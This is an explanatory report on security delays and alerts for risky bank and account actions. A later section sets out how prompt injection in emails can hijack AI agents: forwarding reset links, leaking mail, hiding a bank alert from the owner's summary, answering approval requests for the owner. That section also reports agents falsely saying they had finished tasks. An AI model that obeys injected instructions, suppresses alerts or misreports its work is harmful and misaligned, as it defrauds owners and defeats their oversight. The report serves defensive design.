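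The 70% covers only alerts that succeeded, so it is not the chance that an alert works. A victim who overlooked a text and found the charge on a statement two weeks later would count in the statement group. Half of the 150 victims found the fraud on a statement, and 39% found it through an alert from the bank or someone else.

Victims can take much longer to discover fraud that goes beyond a single card payment. In a survey reported in *Identity theft and societal acceptability of electronic identity* (2024), 35% of identity theft victims thought the misuse had lasted a day or less before they found out, 23% thought it had lasted between a day and a week, and 15% between a week and a month. About half found out for themselves, and service providers notified the rest.

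The table applies the three sets of figures to waits of 1, 12 and 72 hours.

| Group | Aware within 1 hour | Aware within 12 hours | Aware within 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google users who recovered a hijacked account | 22% | Just under 50% | At least 50% |
| Card fraud victims who found out through an alert | 70% | At least 70% | At least 70% |
| Identity theft victims | At most 35% | At most 35% | 35% to 58% |

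None of the three sources gives a figure for 72 hours. The chart of recovery times in the Google study ends at 35 hours, so it can't show how many more owners would respond in time if the wait were 72 hours.

As a rough comparison, suppose 90% of alerts arrive, 95% of the owners who notice can stop the action, and owners react as quickly as the Google users did. Owners would stop about 19% of attacks with a one-hour wait and 42% with a 12-hour wait. With a 72-hour wait, they could stop anywhere from 43% to 86%. The evidence for moving from one hour to 12 is therefore fairly good, but the case for three days depends on common sense about people who are ill, travelling or away from their email for a weekend.

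A provider could fill this gap from its own records. It would need to log when it sent each alert and when the owner objected, and to include attacks that nobody stopped.

### Seeing an alert and doing nothing

Many people read a security notice and do nothing. In *Understanding Users' Interaction with Login Notifications*, Markert, Lassak and colleagues (2022) tested this on 229 Americans who thought they had joined an unrelated study of mental rotation. Participants created an account on the study's website using their own email address. A week later, 119 of them received a notice of a login they had not made, apparently from Chrome on a Windows computer in California. The researchers modelled the notice on 72 real ones and gave participants two days to react.

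Only 26 of the 119 (22%) changed their password. The other 110 participants received the same kind of notice after logging in themselves, and none changed their password, so the notice caused no false alarms.

Getting owners to see the notice was much easier than getting them to act on it. Across both groups, 79% remembered the notice, and the researchers had evidence that about half of the others had at least opened it. Around two-thirds said they had read it immediately, and most of the rest within a few hours.

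Of the people who did nothing about the false login, 15 explained this as a spontaneous reaction, such as not giving it much thought, and 14 found the notice itself suspicious. Eight didn't understand the notice, six were tired of such notices, and six didn't know what to do. Eleven wrongly said they had logged in themselves.

The earlier examples assumed that about 67% of delivered alerts succeed (0.7 × 0.95). If the rate were instead the 22% from this experiment, and delivery stayed at 90%, owners would stop 20% of attacks rather than 60%.

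That is probably too pessimistic for a bank. The account held nothing of value, although only seven of the 119 gave this as their reason. A notice of a new login is also ambiguous, whereas almost anyone would know they hadn't asked to send £20,000 to a stranger. Still, a provider should test whether owners act on its alerts, because counting how many open them would miss most of the problem.

People are slower still when a warning has no deadline. *I'm too Busy to Reset my LinkedIn Password* surveyed 249 LinkedIn users who had received an email in 2016 asking them to reset their passwords. About 46% did so, after an average of 26 days.

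### What an alert has to contain

An owner who has just been interrupted needs to know what somebody requested, when it will take effect, how to stop it, and how to check that the message is real. A bank could write:

> Someone has asked to send £20,000 from your account to a new payee. The money will leave on Thursday 14 May at 3.10 p.m. UK time. If this wasn't you, press Stop below or call the number on the back of your card. You don't need your password. To check this message, open our app yourself and look for request 4471.

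The exact time matters because "in 72 hours" is unclear to someone who opens the email a day late. The subject line should also include the main facts. In the experiment by Markert and colleagues, 6% of those who saw the notice read only the subject line, yet 79% of the real notices the researchers collected had generic subject lines such as "Your account has been logged into".

Nearly all of the 72 real notices explained what to do about an unfamiliar login, but they usually advised changing the password, and only 9% had a button for reporting whether the login was genuine. A new password may not stop a transfer that is already waiting, so the alert should tell the owner to cancel the transfer first and change the password afterwards. Only 21% of the notices explained why the owner was receiving them. Markert and colleagues think this explanation would help people who weren't expecting a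 notice.

Providers shouldn't rely on colour or small print to convey urgency. *I'm trying not to get hacked* (2026) describes how adults with intellectual and developmental disabilities dealt with security notices. One participant leaned in and moved his head to look for a notice but didn't find it until the researcher helped. Another said a red warning meant "Nothing to me", while a third immediately took red to mean the most danger. These are individual reactions, but stating the danger in large, plain words would have helped all three.

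Old phone numbers and trusted contacts should get the shorter message recommended earlier, with the same means of stopping the action.

### Too many alerts, and fake ones

Bursztein and colleagues found notices essential against hijackers, but advise services to send few so that users know they matter. For example, a service that alerts owners to every new login might send 10,000 alerts a day per million users. Even if each of the roughly nine daily hijackings among those users triggers an alert, only about one alert in 1,100 is about a hijacking. If the service instead alerts owners only to held actions, and genuine users request 100 of those a day, the share rises to about one in 12.

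Users seem to want something similar. Only 9% of Markert and colleagues' participants wanted a notice of every login, while 60% wanted one for a login from a new device. Five of the 150 card fraud victims suggested alerts for every transaction.

Repeating an alert about one pending transfer is different from alerting the owner about everything, because each reminder concerns the same unresolved danger. The reminders should stop once the owner cancels the transfer or approves it on a device that was linked to the account well before the request.

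Fake alerts may do more harm than frequent ones. More participants in the login experiment distrusted the notice than were tired of such notices, with good reason. Mackey lost Fly.io's X account to a fake alert, and SentinelLABS's *X Phishing* describes a campaign that used fake login notices to steal other X accounts. Which?'s *Hackers stole my account and Apple won't give it back* describes an airline pilot who fell for an email that appeared to be from the Apple Store about a subscription he didn't recognise.

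Even an alert from a genuine address can be a false alarm. In January 2026 many Instagram users received password reset emails they hadn't requested. Volvoikar (2026) reported in Techlicious that the emails came from Instagram's real security address because a flaw had let an outsider trigger them. Meta, which owns Instagram, fixed the flaw and told people they could safely ignore the emails. An intruder who can trigger false alarms could send several in the week before a theft so that the owner ignores the real alert.

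Markert and colleagues found that X and three other major services told users to spot fake websites by looking for a padlock symbol in the browser, but fake websites can display one too. It is safer to tell owners to ignore the links and look for the request in the service's app, or on its website after typing the address themselves. A password manager also helps, because it won't offer to fill in a password on the wrong website. According to Fly.io's post, this would have exposed the fake X page.

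If the real stop button never asks for a password, owners can simply remember that any "stop" page that asks for one is fake. Pressing the real button also doesn't risk exposing a password, because the owner doesn't type one.

### A way to stop the action without the login

Intruders often change the password first, so a cancel button that requires logging in may be useless to the owner. The games company Rec Room puts a "Recover Account" button in the email that reports a changed email address. For the next 30 days, the owner can press it to reverse the change and receive a temporary password. Facebook and Instagram similarly send a special link to the previous email address, according to Meta's *If your account was hacked or someone is using it*. NIST also suggests a button for quickly disabling a login method attached to the wrong account.

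These buttons are risky because whoever holds the old mailbox can press them. Google estimated in 2014 that email providers had expired 7% of its users' secondary addresses and let other people register them. A stranger with such an address could use a button like Rec Room's to take the account from its owner.

Stopping an action and recovering an account should be separate powers. Anyone who receives the alert can stop the action, but doing so gives them no access to the account, so a stranger who stops it causes only a nuisance.

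As with phone notifications, the alert shouldn't contain a button for approving the request, such as "This was me". An owner can shorten the wait by using a device registered well before the request or by proving their identity to staff.

Pressing Stop is quick once the owner sees the alert. *DuoLungo* (Prapty and Tsudik, 2026) studied 2,559 people at the University of California, Irvine, who approved logins through the Duo phone app, and found that a prompt added nearly eight seconds on average. Those people had just triggered the prompt and were waiting for it, so the figure doesn't measure how soon they would notice an unexpected one. About 44% of survey respondents also reported at least one failed login with Duo. An owner needs a second way to stop the action, such as a phone line with staff on duty at night.

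Some mail filters automatically open links to check for malware, so a link that cancels a transfer as soon as it is opened would cancel many genuine transfers. The link should instead lead to a page where a person has to press a button to cancel.

#### Freeze first, investigate afterwards

Once somebody presses Stop, the service should freeze the action before trying to find out who is telling the truth. Fly.io's staff took this approach when they cut off every colleague who might have leaked the password, and nobody innocent lost access for long.

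An investigation can easily take longer than the security delay. Rec Room's support team may take one to three business days to review a case. Suppose a bank works at that pace and places a 72-hour hold on a transfer that a thief requests at 5 p.m. on Friday. The owner objects on Saturday, and the bank finishes its review on Wednesday evening. If the hold keeps counting down during the review, the money leaves on Monday, two days before the review ends.

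The freeze should cover everything an intruder might try next, including other pending transfers, new payees and changes to the contact details. It shouldn't block rent or small card payments, because the owner will be slower to press Stop if that shuts down the whole account.

Protecting an alert from attackers doesn't help if the action is complete before the alert arrives. An ICANN working group recommended in 2025 that registrars notify a domain's owner within ten minutes of issuing the code that authorises a transfer to another registrar. ICANN's Business Constituency, which represents commercial users, had objected to this proposal because somebody might use the code before the notice went out, leaving the owner no effective chance to invalidate it (BC, 2024). Delaying the code's release and notifying the owner when the delay begins would answer this objection.

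### When the intruder cancels the owner's request

Intruders can use the controls meant to stop them to block the owner instead, as Microsoft's rules illustrate. Replacing all the contact details used to verify a Microsoft account takes 30 days to go into effect. According to Microsoft's *What does “Security info change is still pending” mean?*, the company sends notices to the old contacts throughout that time and blocks sensitive actions such as changing the password. Cancelling the change requires access to the old contacts, and an owner who didn't request it can report it from the same page.

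This works well when the old contacts belong to the owner. In *Compromised Microsoft Account*, Anderson (2026) describes a case where the old contact belonged to an intruder. Malware had stolen a login session, and because the account had no security email address, the intruder added one. When Anderson tried to replace it, the 30-day wait began. An adviser on Microsoft's forum replied that the intruder could cancel the request, in which case Anderson should try again and hope the intruder didn't notice. Support staff could not shorten the wait.

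Lo (2026), in *Account linked to hacker's email and can't be changed*, described a similar position. Lo had recovered the account through Microsoft's form and changed the password, yet the intruder's address would stay on the account for another 30 days. Neither owner reported that the intruder had cancelled anything, but both had to worry about it for a month.

Microsoft also keeps a login method working for 30 days after someone removes it, according to its *What does "Scheduled for removal" mean?*. This protects an owner whose phone number an intruder has tried to delete, but it also keeps an intruder's number working for just as long after the owner tries to delete it.

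A service can partly fix this by trusting older contacts over newer ones, as recommended earlier for confirming payments. That rule would not have helped Anderson, whose account had no older contact. The service would have needed other evidence, such as which computer had used the account for years or who had the receipts for past purchases. In Lo's case, Microsoft had already accepted the owner's identity, so it could have suspended every contact added since the break-in.

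Apple automatically cancels a recovery request if the account is in use during the wait, according to its support article, quoted in the forum thread *No response to account recovery request by expected date*. An owner who misses every alert can therefore block an impostor just by using their phone. But an intruder who is already logged in could presumably block the owner's recovery in the same way.

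Apple also lets owners cancel a recovery they didn't request. In *Cancel account recovery*, Trickn (2023) asked how to do this, and the reply quoted Apple's advice to follow the instructions in the confirmation email.

If the owner and the intruder can each cancel the other's requests, neither can finish anything. This is tolerable for a bank transfer, because the money stays where it is, but a stalled account recovery leaves the intruder in the account, reading the owner's mail. After the first disputed cancellation, the service should suspend both sides' power to cancel, end all sessions, and have a person check who owns the account. This requires paying staff, which many free services won't do.

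### What silence should mean

A service has to decide what happens if nobody responds before the wait ends. Most of the delays described so far let the action go ahead, so an attacker who suppresses the alert only has to wait. If the service instead blocks the action unless somebody confirms it, hiding the alert doesn't help the attacker.

Blocking can also stop transfers that the owner wants. An owner who requests a transfer and then leaves for a week without the phone that confirms it will return to find that the money never moved. Owners who are away and haven't requested anything lose nothing, and blocking protects them the most because no alert would have reached them in time.

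The two costs can be compared. Let *a* be the share of held requests that come from attackers, *L* the loss when an attack succeeds, and *m* the chance that the owner fails to stop an attack. Let *f* be the chance that an attacker can fake a confirmation, *g* the share of genuine requests that owners fail to confirm in time, and *C* the cost of each of those delays. The average cost per request is then:

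Silence allows: a × m × L

Silence blocks: a × f × L + (1 − a) × g × C

In an invented example, one request in 1,000 comes from an attacker, owners miss 40% of attacks (*m* = 0.4), and attackers can fake 5% of confirmations. Owners fail to confirm 10% of genuine requests, and each failure costs £20. Blocking unconfirmed transfers is then cheaper for amounts above about £5,700. If attackers learn to suppress every alert, owners miss every attack (*m* = 1) and the threshold falls to about £2,100.

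The result depends heavily on *f*, so a service should use this default only for owners who can confirm in a way that an intruder probably can't, such as with a phone registered months ago or by visiting a branch.

Blocking an action until the owner approves it suits actions that are rare, valuable, hard to reverse and seldom urgent, such as selling a domain name, moving a pension or sending savings to a new payee. For small payments and changes that the service can undo, waiting for approval would do more harm than the fraud, so it is better to let silence count as consent.

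Account recovery is harder, because a genuine owner who has lost every device and password has no way left to confirm the request. If unconfirmed requests were blocked, these owners could never get back in. Google holds unusual recovery requests for a few hours to several days and notifies the owner, who can deny the request. Google's *Why your account recovery request is delayed* adds that someone who regains access to a familiar device during the delay can try again and may get in sooner.

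*SoK* discusses a more extreme proposal, break-glass encryption. Anyone who knows the account's email address can request access, and they get it unless the owner objects within a set time. The owner's silence is the only evidence that the request is genuine, so a relative could open the account of someone who had died or was in a coma. The researchers doubt that the scheme would ever be feasible for the general public. They also note that Apple's ordinary recovery contacts have a milder version of the same problem, although Apple has a separate procedure for the dead that requires a death certificate.

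A service should count the owner's silence in favor of an account recovery request only if it also has other evidence, such as an identity document, a code from a trusted contact or a long history of logins from the same computer. It should wait longer when that evidence is weaker.

Owners could also choose what happens when they don't respond to an alert. Someone about to spend two months at sea might ask the bank to block every large transfer they haven't confirmed, while someone buying a house might want the payment to go through unless they object. The bank should apply a stricter setting immediately, but treat any request to loosen it as a risky action and block it unless the owner confirms.

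## Why an alert about a hijacked AI agent must not pass through that agent

Some owners no longer read most of their email. *Agentic Email* (2026), an essay on the software developer Martin Fowler's website, describes people who let an AI agent read every message, decide which to ignore, draft some replies for approval and send others by itself. By November, Siegler was predicting in *Blame My AI Agent* (2026) that people would start excusing missed email by saying their agent hadn't flagged it.

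A bank's alert about a held transfer arrives in the mailbox the agent manages. If an attacker has hijacked the agent and used it to request that transfer, the attacker can also use it to hide the alert from the owner.

### How an outsider takes control

An AI agent runs on a language model, which takes in text and produces more text, including commands to other software. The model receives the owner's request and any emails or web pages the agent is working on as one run of text. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, explains that models can't reliably tell which instructions in that text came from the owner. An outsider can therefore write an instruction into an email, and the model may obey it. Willison named this prompt injection. An agent is hijacked when it follows an outsider's instructions while holding its owner's permissions.

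Willison gives the example of an email addressed to "Simon's assistant". The sender claims that Simon wants his password-reset emails forwarded to the sender's address and then deleted from his inbox. If the assistant complied, the sender could request a reset at any website where Simon had an account and use the forwarded link to get in. Simon would get no warning, because the assistant would have deleted the reset email.

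Willison's *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* describes a similar flaw in the commercial email program Superhuman. When a user asked the program's AI to summarise recent mail, text hidden in one email caused it to send the contents of dozens of other messages, some of them financial, legal or medical, to an outsider's online form. Superhuman's maker has since fixed the flaw.

The owner may notice nothing at the time. In tests reported in *Control at Stake* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2025), the injected text that hijacked email agents also told them to finish whatever the owner had asked for, so the owner who asked for the latest email still got it.

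Most of the defences described so far are designed to detect access by a stranger, but a hijacked agent uses the owner's session and device, with permissions the owner granted. No notice of an unfamiliar login goes out because nobody has logged in. Singapore's cooling-off period for new devices wouldn't start either, because the device isn't new.

A new password may not help for long, because the owner will probably reconnect the agent, and the outsider's email may still be in the mailbox for the agent to read again. Some agents can also save an instruction permanently. OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent program, keeps the agent's operating instructions in files that the agent can edit, and feeds them to the model every time it runs. An injected instruction saved there would keep working after the email was gone, much as a mailbox rule does.

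Unlike a thief with a password, an outsider who hijacks the agent can act only through it, and so can do only what the agent has permission to do.

### What the agent can reach

A hijacked agent connected only to a mailbox has the reach shown in the mailbox row of the earlier table of compromises. An agent that runs on the owner's computer may also have access to the browser, the chat programs and any texts that the phone copies to the computer. It could close or cover the bank's warning banner.

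Agents on phones can reach even more, because they commonly operate other apps through the phone's accessibility tools (Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues, 2026, *I-HITL*). Phone malware uses the same tools, so a provider should treat such an agent like a thief holding the unlocked phone.

Many owners also deal with their agent through a chat window, where the agent writes everything they see. Such an agent can fail to deliver an alert, reword it, move it out of the owner's view or answer it itself.

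### Carrying the alert

The simplest arrangement is to have the agent tell its owner before it does anything risky. A hijacked agent can simply stay silent.

By default, OpenClaw wakes the agent every 30 minutes to check whether anything needs the owner's attention. If the agent replies with a code meaning that all is well, OpenClaw discards the reply and the owner sees nothing. A hijacked agent could send that code at all 144 checks during a 72-hour hold, and the silence would look normal to the owner.

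Even an agent that nobody has hijacked can misreport what it has done. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), 20 researchers had two weeks to probe and try to break six OpenClaw agents that had their own email accounts, chat access and computers. In several cases, an agent reported finishing a task it had not finished. One agent, Ash, had no tool for deleting an email that contained a secret. It reset its email account and reported that the secret was gone, but the data was still recoverable.

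An owner who tells an agent to cancel a transfer should therefore check with the bank that the transfer has stopped.

### Wording it

Phones and mail programs increasingly show AI-written summaries of messages. Apple's phones began summarising notifications in 2024 and soon made some famous mistakes. They shortened a New York Times headline about an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister to "Netanyahu arrested" (Willison, 2024). Another summary, quoted by AppleInsider, read "Luigi Mangione shoots himself", about a murder suspect who was alive and in custody.

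The BBC complained in January 2025 that Apple's AI-generated news summaries in some cases "completely contradict" its reporting, according to PYMNTS's *Apple Under Fire for Fake AI-Generated News Summaries*. Apple turned the feature off for news apps. heise online's *AI summaries reactivated* reports that Apple later turned it back on in a test version of iOS 26, where it again produced odd results.

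Those errors are old by AI standards, but a newer test also found problems. AI Forensics' *On-Device Foundational Biases* (2026) reports a test using 900 short scenarios that the organisation wrote to be ambiguous. In 15% of cases, Apple's summaries invented a connection that wasn't in the text, compared with 6% for a Google model a third of the size. The error rate for bank alerts is probably lower, because the scenarios tested for social stereotypes and a bank's alert should be much less ambiguous.

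A summary of an alert is more likely to leave something out than to invent something. Kohno (2026), in *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, asked language models to summarise videos, and most of the summaries omitted the video's central event. In a separate experiment, people watched a video of a car accident involving a pedestrian and then read an AI summary of it. Those who read a misleading summary remembered the event significantly less accurately than those who read a correct one. Videos are harder to summarise than a four-line email, but the second finding suggests that a bad summary can weaken an owner's memory of an alert even after they have seen the original.

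A program might shorten the previous section's sample alert to "£20,000 transfer leaves Thursday". The shortened alert is accurate, but it omits that the request may have come from a stranger and that there is a way to stop the transfer.

Google began extending Gmail's AI summaries to all adult users of its Workspace business service on 10 November 2026. The summaries are on unless the user turns them off, according to a Google note quoted in *Gmail Turned On AI for Your Whole Team. Decide Where It Stays* (Alamo, 2026). Personal accounts and some business editions already had them (Sood, 2026, *Google brings Gemini email summaries and writing tools to more Gmail users*). The feature summarises long threads, so it should not summarise a single alert, but an alert and several reminders under one subject line might count as a thread.

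None of these sources measures how often a summary causes an owner to miss a security alert. A bank can reduce the risk from careless shortening by putting the most important instruction first, such as "Stop this £20,000 transfer if you didn't request it". This doesn't protect against a hijacked agent, which can replace the text with "Your bank has confirmed your transfer".

### Sorting it out of view

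An agent that sorts mail can suppress an alert without deleting or changing it. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested this in a public contest, described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* In one scenario, a user asks an agent to check for urgent email. A fake marketing email in the inbox contains an instruction to mark an email about a critical contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. When the attack works, the user gets an ordinary-looking summary and misses the deadline.

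The contest drew 464 people, who made about 272,000 attempts against 13 AI models in 41 scenarios. To succeed, an attack generally had to make the agent do something harmful and leave no sign of it in the agent's final reply. Attempts succeeded 0.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, and 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the least resistant.

Real attackers would usually succeed less often than the contestants, who could see the conversation they were attacking and knew exactly which action to aim for. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their figures as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. But they counted each attempt separately, and a real attacker can send more than one email.

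A malicious mailbox rule appears in the settings, where the owner can find and delete it. When an agent leaves an alert out of its summary, the only trace may be a line in its activity log, and Dziemian and colleagues consider such logs too long and complex for people to check effectively. Exempting the bank's messages from mailbox rules, as proposed earlier, would keep the alert in the inbox, but an owner who reads only the agent's summary would still miss it.

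Limiting the agent's permissions solves part of this problem. *Agentic Email* describes one person's agent, which can read email but has no internet connection and writes draft replies to a plain text file for a human to review. An outsider can't make that agent delete an alert or forward a reset link. But the agent can still leave the alert out of its summary, since that requires only permission to read email.

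### Answering it

Services often treat a response to a message as evidence that the owner approves of a request. An agent with access to the owner's mailbox can give most of the usual responses, such as clicking a link, entering a code from an email, or sending the fraud team a friendly reply.

*Agents of Chaos* includes a case that shows how easily such a check becomes circular. A researcher pretending to be Andy, the owner of two agents named Doug and Mira, emailed them to say that an impostor had taken over his email and his account on the chat service Discord, and that they should stop listening to the fake Andy. Both agents correctly refused, but they verified Andy's identity by asking the same Discord account that the email said had been taken over. Andy replied "I am still me, your creator", and both agents accepted this as proof.

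Andy still controlled the Discord account, so the agents reached the right answer, but an impostor in control of it would have typed much the same thing. The agents then reassured each other, and one called their agreement "good redundancy", although both had relied on that same account. They made the same mistake as someone who counts a text and an app notification on one phone as two channels.

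If a bank emails a customer to ask whether a transfer is genuine, the customer's hijacked agent can reply that it is. Asking a second agent that reads the same mailbox wouldn't help.

Owners who discover the problem themselves also need a way to stop an agent without having to persuade it, such as a page at the bank or mail service where they can withdraw its access. In this case, when the researcher offered other evidence, such as a photograph, Doug replied that accepting it would mean "letting you define what counts as proof". That was sensible, but if the real Andy had been locked out of Discord, he would have had no way to warn his own agents.

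The table shows how much of this interference is possible with different permissions.

| Agent's access | Withhold or delete an alert | Reword it | Leave it out of a summary | Answer it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can read email only | No | In its summary | Yes | No |
| Full use of the mailbox | Yes | In its summary | Yes | By email |
| Mailbox and web browser | Yes | In its summary | Yes | By email and on websites |
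| Wide control of the owner's computer | Anything that arrives there | Anything shown there | Yes | Wherever the owner is logged in |

### A limit on every approval system

Breckenridge and colleagues proved that as long as everything passes through the agent, no message exists that only a human could answer. A longer code or a trickier question doesn't change this. They studied approval, where an action goes ahead only after a person agrees to it. They call a system "inalienable human-in-the-loop", or I-HITL, if the agent can't give that approval in the person's place.

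Their model has three parties. There is a human, a platform that the agent controls (such as the owner's computer), and a service (such as a bank) that decides whether to carry out the action. The human and the service can communicate only through the platform. A good approval system should have two properties:

- **Completeness.** If everyone follows the rules and the human approves an action, the service accepts the approval.
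- **Approval-binding.** The service never accepts an approval for an action unless the human was shown that action and approved it.

The theorem is that no system with only these three parties can have both properties.

To prove this, suppose a system is complete. The messages a human sends depend only on what the human receives and whether they decide to say yes. The platform handles everything the human would receive, so it can run a software copy of the human's part. When the service asks for approval, the platform passes the request to the copy, sets the copy's decision to yes, and returns its reply.

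The service then receives exactly the messages that a willing human would have sent. Since it accepts those from a human, it has to accept them here too. The real human never received a request, so the system isn't approval-binding.

A common example is a code that a bank emails to the owner. The agent reads the code in the owner's mailbox and enters it, so the bank receives the correct code. In the tests that accompany the proof, injected text caused agents built on many recent models to get through approval steps meant to require a human.

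The model assumes that the human and the service start with no shared secrets, which is stricter than real life. An owner may share a password with the service, but a hijacked computer can record it the first time the owner types it. A printed list of single-use codes would be harder to abuse, but the computer could still show the owner a £20 payment, collect the next code and use it to authorise a £20,000 transfer.

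#### What a trusted entity has to do

The way out is to add a fourth party that the agent doesn't control, which Breckenridge and colleagues call a trusted entity. It could be a separate device or a bank branch. They prove that a secure system needs one, but that having one isn't enough, because its connections matter as well. If H is the human, S the service and T the trusted entity, approval can be secure exactly when:

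(T can show H something the agent can't read, or H can tell T something the agent can't forge)

and

(S can send T something the agent can't read, or T can send S something the agent can't forge)

The agent can take the human's place if the first condition fails, and the device's place if the second fails, for example by registering its own key when the owner signs up.

A trusted entity can still fail to protect the owner if it is a security key, a small device with a button but no screen. The agent can't press the button, but the owner must rely on the computer's screen to see what they are approving. The agent can therefore display a harmless request and use the owner's press to approve a different one.

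### Why alerts need more than approvals do

Part of the proof applies directly to alerts. A hijacked platform can discard the bank's alert and, if the bank asks for an acknowledgement, produce one from its copy of the human. The bank can't distinguish this from an owner who read the alert and was happy for the transfer to go ahead, so it can't find out through the agent whether the owner has seen a warning.

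The remedy carries over less well to security delays. In the model, the attacker can drop or delay messages on every channel, even those to and from the trusted entity. This does little harm to an approval system, because the money doesn't move until an approval arrives. But when a security delay lets the action go ahead unless somebody objects, blocking the alert lets the money leave because the owner doesn't know to object.

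| Message | If the agent blocks it | If the agent forges it |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | The action doesn't happen | The action happens without the owner |
| Alert | The owner doesn't know to object | The owner gets a false alarm |
| Objection | The action goes ahead | A genuine action stops |

The main danger for approvals is that an attacker forges them, while for alerts and objections it is that an attacker blocks them. A device that works well for approvals may therefore be useless for alerts. Suppose the owner has an approval device with its own screen and buttons, connected to the bank only through a cable to a laptop. A hijacked agent on the laptop can't fake a button press, but it can block every alert to the device, leaving the screen blank until the wait is over.

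The alert channel and the stop route thus each need a connection that the agent can't cut for the whole delay, which the theorem doesn't require. A text message sent directly to a phone the agent can't operate meets this requirement, even though text messages fail Breckenridge and colleagues' test for approvals. A thief may be able to fake a text from the bank, but a fake warning does much less harm than a missing one.

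A bank can also make a blocked alert as harmless as a blocked approval by starting the 72-hour clock only after the owner acknowledges the alert on a trusted device. An agent that suppressed the alert would then delay its own transfer indefinitely. This approach has the same drawback as blocking by default, described earlier.

### Whether better models would be enough

There is evidence that models are getting better at ignoring injected instructions, which some might take to mean that an owner with a good model could safely let the agent pass on alerts. In Breckenridge and colleagues' tests, the Claude models were the only ones that no attack fooled. The models in the contest by Dziemian and colleagues came out in 2025, so newer ones have since replaced them.

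But the reply overlooks the probability that matters here, which is the chance that the agent suppresses an alert once it has been hijacked. That chance can be far higher than one in 1,000 even if the model obeys only one injected email in 1,000. The alert matters only if the agent has already obeyed the outsider and requested the transfer, and the outsider's instructions can cover the alert as well. A better model makes hijackings rarer, which is very valuable, but it doesn't make it safer to send alerts through an agent that has been hijacked.

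Some attackers will forget to tell the hijacked agent to hide the alert, and the agent may pass it on as usual. Owners shouldn't count on this, because the contest normally required participants to hide the attack, and hundreds of them managed it at least some of the time, succeeding 8,648 times in total.

Rare failures also add up when attacks take little effort. If an email with injected instructions worked on one agent in 2,000, a tenth of the lowest rate in the contest, sending it to 100,000 agents would hijack about 50.

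A bank also doesn't choose the model that a customer's agent runs on. One customer may use the model most resistant to attack and another a cheap or outdated one, and the bank usually can't tell which. It also can't assume that a more capable model is safer. Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak link between a model's capability and its resistance to attack, and the model that did worst in their contest was highly capable.

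Researchers disagree somewhat about how deep the problem of prompt injection goes. Shapira and colleagues call it "a structural feature" of these systems, because instructions and data reach the model in the same form. Breckenridge and colleagues are more hopeful about improvement and advise using the latest models where possible. They still consider this "not a solid foundation for security", since new attacks keep appearing. They also note that a fault in training might lead an agent to act against its owner without any outsider's involvement.

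Alerts can be protected without settling how well the agent resists attacks. Texting the owner directly costs a few pence and works equally well whether the agent resists 99% of attacks or 99.99%.

### Letting the agent pass on a copy

The agent can still be given the alert, as long as the owner also gets a direct text. Someone who talks to an assistant all day may see its message hours before checking their texts. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the text reaches the owner in time in 80% of cases, and that an agent that hasn't been hijacked passes on the alert in 90%. If the two fail independently, at least one alert arrives in 98% of cases (1 − 0.2 × 0.1). If an outsider has hijacked the agent, the figure falls to 80%, because only the text can be relied on.

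The bank should plan around the 80% by sending the direct alert every time, continuing to send reminders after the agent reports that the owner has been told, and ignoring any answer the agent gives on the owner's behalf. The agent can safely act alone only when asking the bank to stop a transfer, because a false request to stop only causes a delay.

The extra copy carries a small risk, because a hijacked agent could use it to discredit the direct alert. For instance, the agent could tell the owner that the bank is testing its warning system today and that any texts can be ignored. The direct alert should therefore include instructions not to ask an AI assistant whether it is genuine, and to check by phoning the bank or opening the bank's app on a device the assistant can't use.

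## Building an alert path outside the agent

A bank that texts its customers directly already sends its warnings outside their agents' reach. But many agents act through systems that send no warning, or hold a company's bank login and can pay any invoice immediately. Their owners need a gateway, which is software the agent doesn't control and must go through to take any consequential action. The gateway holds the bank login, so the agent can request a payment but can't make one.

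Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill built and tested a gateway of this kind in *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026). Their gateway waits for the owner to approve each risky action. The version below uses most of the same steps but lets the action go ahead after 24 hours unless the owner objects.

### A $2,000 payment, step by step

Suppose an agent handles a small company's invoices. At 10 a.m. on Monday it asks the gateway to pay $2,000 to a supplier the company has never paid before. The request contains the supplier's account number, the amount and an invoice reference. If the agent also had the bank login, perhaps through a browser session left open on its computer, an attacker who hijacked it could pay directly and skip every later step.

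The gateway then checks the payment against its rules, which hold any payment to a new payee. An agent that could edit those rules, or label its own requests as routine, would never trigger a hold. The gateway also can't rely on the agent's claim that the owner made a request. In one test by Kodathala and colleagues, that claim alone let a hijacked agent write to its memory without approval.

A hijacked agent may also split a large payment into small ones that each fall below the limit for a hold. In the tests, this always worked until the gateway began adding up the payments, after which it never did. The gateway's default rule requires fresh approval after five actions or $200 in ten minutes. Unless another rule stopped it, an agent that stayed just under $200 every ten minutes could still spend almost $29,000 in a day, so a gateway also needs a daily limit.

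Next, the gateway stores the exact action. This must include the account number itself, not a pointer to an invoice file or address-book entry, because the agent may be able to edit those during the 24 hours. The gateway also computes a fingerprint of the stored details, a short code that changes if any character in them changes.

The gateway uses the clock on its own machine to set the release for 10 a.m. on Tuesday. An agent that could set the start time could backdate the request by a day. If it could edit the request without restarting the clock, it could ask for $20, wait 23 hours and raise the amount to $2,000. Any change therefore has to create a new request, with a new alert and a new 24-hour wait.

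The gateway writes the alert from the stored details, looks up the phone number in its own records, and texts the alert to that phone, which the agent can't operate. An agent that controlled the wording could describe the payment as a refund, and one that controlled the number could send the alert to an outsider. If the text bounces, the gateway tries another contact and restarts the delay.

The owner can press Stop on the phone, which freezes the payment at the gateway, or let it go through. The Stop message must not pass through the agent's computer, because a hijacked agent would discard it. The agent also must not be able to lift the freeze, or it could wait until the owner had gone to bed and restart the payment.

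At 10 a.m. on Tuesday, the gateway makes the payment only if all of these are true:

- The details still match the fingerprint.
- 24 hours have passed since the alert went out.
- Nobody has pressed Stop.
- The gateway has not already made this payment.

The gateway pays from its stored copy of the details, because the agent could supply a different account number if asked to send them again. Kodathala and colleagues tested swapping the details after approval. The swap worked every time when the owner had approved a whole session instead of a particular action, but never against a gateway that executed only the stored action.

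The software itself adds almost no delay, since the gateway took about 3.5 milliseconds to process a request that needed approval. The main drawback is that the supplier gets paid a day late.

### Permissions to withhold

A hijacked agent may be able to bypass the gateway using permissions that seem unrelated to payments. The table lists the permissions to withhold.

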